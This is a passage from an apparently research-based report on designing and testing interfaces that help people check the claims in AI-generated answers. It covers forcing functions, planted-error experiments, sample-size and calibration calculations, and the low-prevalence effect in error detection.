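Interviewees similarly said they concentrated on the sources behind a paper's central argument and skipped the background. One said they checked key sources more to learn about the research than to find mistakes.

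These priorities are a reasonable starting point, but people don't necessarily check where the errors are. Reviewers check specific data from a source no more thoroughly than background, although a language model can easily get a figure wrong. Background claims can matter too. Fang and colleagues describe a short 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics. Authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. By 2017, fewer than 20% of the citing papers had mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. A reviewer who saw the claim as familiar background would have had no reason to open the letter.

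Reviewers' habits also don't transfer completely to AI answers. One interviewee left most of the checking to the authors because he considered it their responsibility. An AI answer has no author who has read the sources and will take responsibility for them.

The obstacles that keep reviewers from checking are more likely to apply to any reader. Of the 203 reviewers, 88% named lack of time, 63% difficulty finding the exact passage, and 40% lack of access to the cited paper. When Fang and colleagues asked what tools they wanted, 72 described help with locating the supporting passage, 12 asked for flags on doubtful citations, and 5 asked for confidence scores or colours. Opening the evidence at the right sentence would meet the most common request. An interface can't open a paper that the reader's library doesn't pay for unless the developer has the right to display it.

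### Requiring a decision for each claim

An interface can also require the reader to mark every claim as accepted, edited or rejected before she can finish. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe PaperTrail as this kind of design, but its users could submit a draft without opening any evidence, so we can learn little from its results about the effect of requiring a decision on each claim.

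Such a requirement would address the gap between trust and behaviour. The participant who considered the answer "close enough" never had to give a verdict on any single claim. If he had, he might have found it harder to accept one he doubted. A list of verdicts would also show which claims a reader had judged, which an editing score can't.

However, the eTracer experiment shows that asking readers for a decision isn't enough. Participants had to decide on every sentence, yet they kept most of the contradicted ones unless they also had links to the contradicting evidence.

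A hurried reader could click "accept" 20 times in 40 seconds and leave a record that looks like a full check. The interface could disable the buttons until the evidence has been on screen for a few seconds, but that would also slow down careful readers and wouldn't make anyone read it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues note that people abandon or work around systems with too much friction, and cite earlier studies in which forcing people to engage with explanations made them less satisfied.

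Designers could require a decision on only a few claims, such as flagged ones or those the reader's conclusion depends on, but readers would then make no decision about an error in any other claim.

He and Liu's follow-up experiment had a related rule that participants had to cite at least four different sources before submitting an essay. Everyone had to follow it, so we can't tell from the results whether it improved the essays. Participants could also easily satisfy the rule without checking the sources, because they could drag a citation into the essay without opening the source.

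### Showing fewer claims

If readers have time for only a few checks, a shorter list of claims might get more of them to start checking. PaperTrail users clicked on evidence features about 12 times per task on average, too few to cover 20 claims even if each click had opened a different one. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest showing only the bar that summarises how many relevant claims an answer includes, and opening the details on request. This reduces clutter, but readers again have to click to see the details, which most people don't do.

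Hiding trivial or repetitive claims is safer than hiding every claim after the tenth. Either way, the interface should show how many claims it has hidden.

An alternative is to keep all the claims and show less source text. Summary Verification Space does this by compressing the parts of each document that aren't relevant to the summary.

Assistants could also write shorter answers. At 25 seconds per claim, a reader could check a six-claim answer in two and a half minutes, and might be willing to do so. But a shorter answer leaves out more of what the sources contain, and users' preference for more citations in *Search Arena* suggests that they may like it less, even if it is the only kind they would check in full.

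## Testing whether a design helps people catch errors

A team that builds or buys a claim-checking interface has to test it on its own kind of documents, with claims it already knows to be right or wrong. The team can't assume the interface will work as well as a similar design did in a published experiment, because links and marks on doubtful text each helped readers in some experiments but not in others.

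### A test procedure

1. Choose the baseline. Compare the new design with what readers use now. If they usually have the source open in another window, the baseline group needs the source too.
2. Collect the claims. Use real errors from the product's own model if there are enough, and plant the rest.
3. Fix the share of wrong claims and keep it the same for every design.
4. Include faults in the interface, such as a link to the wrong passage or a flag on a correct claim.
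5. Assign people to designs at random. If each person uses both designs, vary the order.
6. For each claim, record the verdict, the time, the evidence opened and the reader's confidence. Calculate error detection and false alarms separately.
7. Decide which results would stop the design before looking at the data.

Real errors are the ones readers will meet, but finding them is slow. If 5% of a model's claims are wrong, the team must check about 800 claims to find 40 errors, which would take nearly 18 hours at the 80 seconds per unaided check assumed earlier. A small sample may contain no errors. Irons and colleagues had to plant errors because they found that all 15 answers their model had extracted from three news articles were right. They edited the planted answers to match the right ones in format and level of detail, so that readers couldn't recognise them by their style.

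Planting errors also lets the team write a right and a wrong version of every claim and show each version to different readers, so that the wrong claims aren't harder to judge just because their subjects are more obscure. But the planted errors may differ from the ones the model makes. For example, if they were all altered figures, source links would probably look more useful than they are.

For step 4, the team needs four kinds of case.

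| Claim | What the interface shows | Correct verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | A link to the supporting passage | Accept |
| Right | A link to an irrelevant passage, or a flag | Accept |
| Wrong | A link to the passage that contradicts it | Reject |
| Wrong | A link to a passage that seems to support it, or no flag where other errors have one | Reject |

Misleading links may be too rare to study at their natural rate, so the team can include extra ones and then adjust the result to match that rate. Suppose readers using a new design catch 75% of errors when the link is good and 30% when it is misleading, and an audit shows that 10% of the product's links for wrong claims are misleading. The expected detection rate is 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 30 = 70.5%. If readers using the current design catch 72%, the new one is slightly worse, although a test with only good links would have shown an improvement.

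Software should log which evidence people open, because their own accounts may be incomplete. Tests should also measure effort separately. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

### How many people to recruit

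Suppose readers catch 50% of wrong claims with the current design, and the team wants to be able to detect a rise to 65%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power) and a 5% risk of a false positive. This worked example is illustrative and doesn't come from a published study:

judgements per group = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 174

Here 0.25 is the largest variance that a yes-or-no outcome can have, 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power, and 0.15 is the difference to detect. Only judgements of wrong claims count, because correct claims contain no errors to catch.

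The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, but a careful reader will tend to catch most errors and a hurried one will tend to miss most. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity, from 0 for none to 1 for identical results from the same person. To correct for it, multiply the number of judgements by

1 + (wrong claims per person − 1) × intraclass correlation

If each person judges four wrong claims and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.2, the test needs 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as many judgements as it would if they were independent. That comes to about 280 judgements per group, from 70 people.

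| Wrong claims per person | Multiplier | Judgements per group | People per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 174 | 174 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 278 | 70 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 418 | 53 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 696 | 44 |

Going from four wrong claims to 16 makes each session about four times as long but saves only 26 people per group.

The team also has to recruit more people than the test requires. Villavicencio and colleagues, whose experiment on uncertainty marks used the same correlation and power, recruited 275 people and excluded 83 for failing screening or attention checks. At that rate, a team that needs 140 people has to recruit about 200.

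By the same calculation, their groups of 48 people with four wrong answers each could reliably show only changes in error detection of about 18 points or more, so the experiment could not confirm the 11-point drop with marks on words. Even with 70 people per group, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so a design could be harmful even if the test finds "no significant difference".

Recruiting more people doesn't make up for using too few errors. If everyone judges the same four wrong claims, the result may depend on those four. A team could write 40 wrong claims and give each person four of them, then use a statistical model that accounts for differences among people and among claims, as Villavicencio and colleagues did.

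### Scoring confidence

Comparing readers' confidence in right verdicts with their confidence in wrong ones can show whether a rise in reported confidence reflects better judgement. A verdict is right if the reader accepts a right claim or rejects a wrong one. The table uses invented ratings from 1 to 5.

| | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current design | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
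| Design A | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Design B | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

Design A makes people more confident in all their judgments, including the wrong ones. Design B barely changes their average confidence, but it makes them less sure of their wrong judgments, so they know which claims to check again.

Villavicencio and colleagues made a similar comparison, but split the confidence ratings by whether the AI's answer was right rather than whether the reader's verdict was. With no marks, people rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.48 out of 5 when the AI was right and 4.08 when it was wrong. With marks on words, the ratings were 4.36 and 3.98. When the AI was wrong, the group that saw marks gave correct yes-or-no answers only 42% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, yet they were still fairly confident.

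The same mismatch appears outside question answering. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised an AI coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of producing evidence that could have exposed the defects.

The difference between the ratings doesn't show whether confidence is too high overall. For that, readers have to state it as a percentage, such as "90% sure". Expected calibration error then measures how far their confidence is from their accuracy. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, report this measure alongside misses and false alarms in a study of people who label medical images. It groups verdicts by stated confidence:

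calibration error = Σ (verdicts in group ÷ all verdicts) × |share right − average stated confidence|

Suppose a reader is 90% sure of 50 verdicts, of which 35 (70%) are right, and 60% sure of another 50, of which 30 (60%) are right. Her calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1. If she had said "65%" every time, the error would have been zero, because 65 of the 100 verdicts were right. But her confidence would then not help identify the 35 wrong verdicts, so the team needs to measure both calibration error and how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

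### Two studies that measured trust

Trust is easier to measure than error detection, because researchers don't need to know which claims are wrong. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes EZCollegeApp, an assistant that suggests answers for application forms from a student's own documents and cites the source of each one. In a pilot with five students and five counsellors, 89% of evaluators said the citations increased their trust in the system, and 87% rated the citations as transparent. Neither figure can be a share of ten people, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers calculated them.

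The pilot can't show whether this extra trust was justified. In automated tests on one simulated student, 92% of the citations were relevant, but only in the sense that the cited text was similar enough in meaning to the answer. If citations reassure people regardless of content, the other 8% would reassure them too. The evaluators also corrected some of the answers, and 85% found this easy. Liu and colleagues could have counted the errors the evaluators caught and missed, but they report only the ratings and the time, 15 to 20 seconds per answer.

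*UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests a prototype with more verification features. The prototype compares an AI answer with company data, web pages and the answers of other AI systems, then ranks answers by how well they pass these checks. Twenty people with experience in user experience design used existing chatbots and then the prototype to choose which problem in Netflix's interface most needed fixing. Their average trust score rose from −0.1 with the chatbots to 3.65 with the prototype, on a scale from −5 to 5.

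Part of that rise may come from practice, because everyone used the prototype second, for a task they had just completed. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for statistical significance. Only two of the five questions behind the score were about confidence and trust in the results, while the others covered efficiency, control and knowing when to use the tool. More importantly, the task had no correct answer, so the study couldn't measure whether people caught errors. One participant found the prototype more reliable but still said, "I wonder if it's really correct."

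More trust can go with worse checking. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper about a questionnaire on people's tendency to leave machines unmonitored, cites research in which people who trusted a system more monitored it less effectively. A team choosing among the three designs in the CSIRO experiment by users' trust in the AI would have picked the written explanations, whose readers caught the fewest errors.

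### Errors are rarer in use than in tests

About 30% of the answers in the CSIRO experiment and half of those in the medical one were wrong. In ordinary use, only one claim in 20 may be wrong. Researchers have long studied how the rarity of targets affects people looking for weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts breast screening, where three or four women in 1,000 have cancer, with standard laboratory searches, where half of the images contain a target.

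People miss more targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. According to *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, the effect occurs even when people can look for as long as they want, as readers of an AI answer usually can.

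*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (a standardised difference of 1.80 in the criterion), but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change significantly (0.13). Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may be somewhat too high.

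Such a shift could make a good test result disappear when readers check claims. Take a reader with a d′ of 2.0 and a c of 0, who catches 84% of errors and raises false alarms on 16% of right claims. If rarer errors move c to 1.0, she catches 50% and raises false alarms on 2%, even though the interface and her ability to tell right claims from wrong ones haven't changed.

Adding a second reader may not reduce missed errors. In one of the experiments that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells when these made up 10% of the images. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate, because a majority vote amplifies whichever mistake most people make.

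The evidence from visual search may not transfer fully to reading. Checking a claim against a passage is a different task from scanning an image. Also, most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of cases, and few conditions had them in more than 10%. One experiment, reported in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found no increase in misses for rare lesions, perhaps because the task was easy, so people may notice glaring errors just as well when they are rare.

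Research on automated systems, which is closer to the task of checking AI answers, has similar findings. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand. But *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that when a system is more reliable, people rely on it more, but not by as much as the improvement warrants. False alarms therefore still matter when errors are rare.

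A team can run a second round with a realistic share of errors. If 5% of claims are wrong, a person needs to check 80 claims to see four errors, which takes about 33 minutes at 25 seconds each. The instructions shouldn't reveal the error rate, because expectations seem to drive much of the effect. For the same reason, the interface shouldn't tell people whether each verdict was right unless the real product would. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people got this feedback after every trial.

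Planting errors during normal use makes it possible to test people without a staged session. Airport X-ray software in many countries adds fake weapons to images of real bags, notifies screeners when they spot one and tracks their performance. An AI assistant could do the same with known errors, as long as it removes each one as soon as the reader has judged it.

However, planted errors change what people notice. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had people search for a T among Ls. Adding displays that always contained a T, with feedback, helped them find more of the rare Ts in the other displays. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the added displays mainly helped people find the kind that appeared in them more often. Readers who see only planted wrong numbers may similarly get better at catching wrong numbers but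 not overstated conclusions. Detection rates for planted errors would then exaggerate how well people catch other errors.

### Other gaps between tests and real use

Participants in a test usually know that their job is to check, and researchers may exclude those who don't check. Irons and colleagues replaced people who rarely opened the evidence. Readers with the full article had to open it only once, while readers with passages or explanations had to open them for at least four of the five answers about an article.

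The main comparison should include everyone the team assigned to a design, whether or not they opened anything. If the team excluded people who never opened the panel, a panel so tedious that half of its readers ignored it would be judged only on the other half.

Even without marks, readers in the medical study clicked a link on more than half of the questions, far more often than people click the sources in Google's AI Overviews. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the prominent links and search panel may have drawn attention to checking. In Yoon and colleagues' study, several designers said it hadn't occurred to them to verify the chatbots' answers. To avoid drawing attention to checking, a team could ask some participants to write a short memo from the AI answer, without mentioning errors to them, and count the wrong claims left in the memo.

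Studies often test laypeople instead of experts because laypeople are easier to recruit. The results of the medical study, for example, may not apply to doctors. Experience can also affect whether people check answers. In earlier workshops by Yoon and colleagues, 27 designers with at least six years of experience questioned the AI's data and wanted ways to verify it. Among 15 designers with less than three years, some found the answers persuasive, while others worried about errors but found checking tedious.

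Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from missing rare errors, though. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals in how much rarity shifted the criterion. A team can therefore use laypeople to find obvious problems, but it should run the final test with the people who will use the product. If it can't find 70 experts per group, it can reduce the number it needs by having each expert use both designs on different claims.

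Results also go out of date when the model changes. Villavicencio and colleagues published in June 2026 but used answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. Newer models' errors may come with fewer clues, such as self-contradictions, so a high detection rate for an old model's errors may not hold for a new model's. The team should repeat the test with fresh errors after each major model update.

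### Results that should stop a design

A team should change or withdraw a design if the test shows any of these results:

- Readers catch fewer errors than with the baseline, even if they are faster and trust the system more.
- Error detection rises, but false alarms rise so much that d′ stays the same. That may still be worthwhile where missed errors are costly, but a plain warning might achieve the same for less.
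- Confidence rises as much on wrong verdicts as on right ones.
- A misleading link or a missing flag makes readers miss errors that they would have caught with the baseline, and the product makes such mistakes often enough to cancel the gain elsewhere.
- Readers open less evidence and don't catch more errors. The design may have persuaded them that the checking is already done.
- The improvement disappears when errors are as rare as in real use, or when nobody tells readers to look for them.
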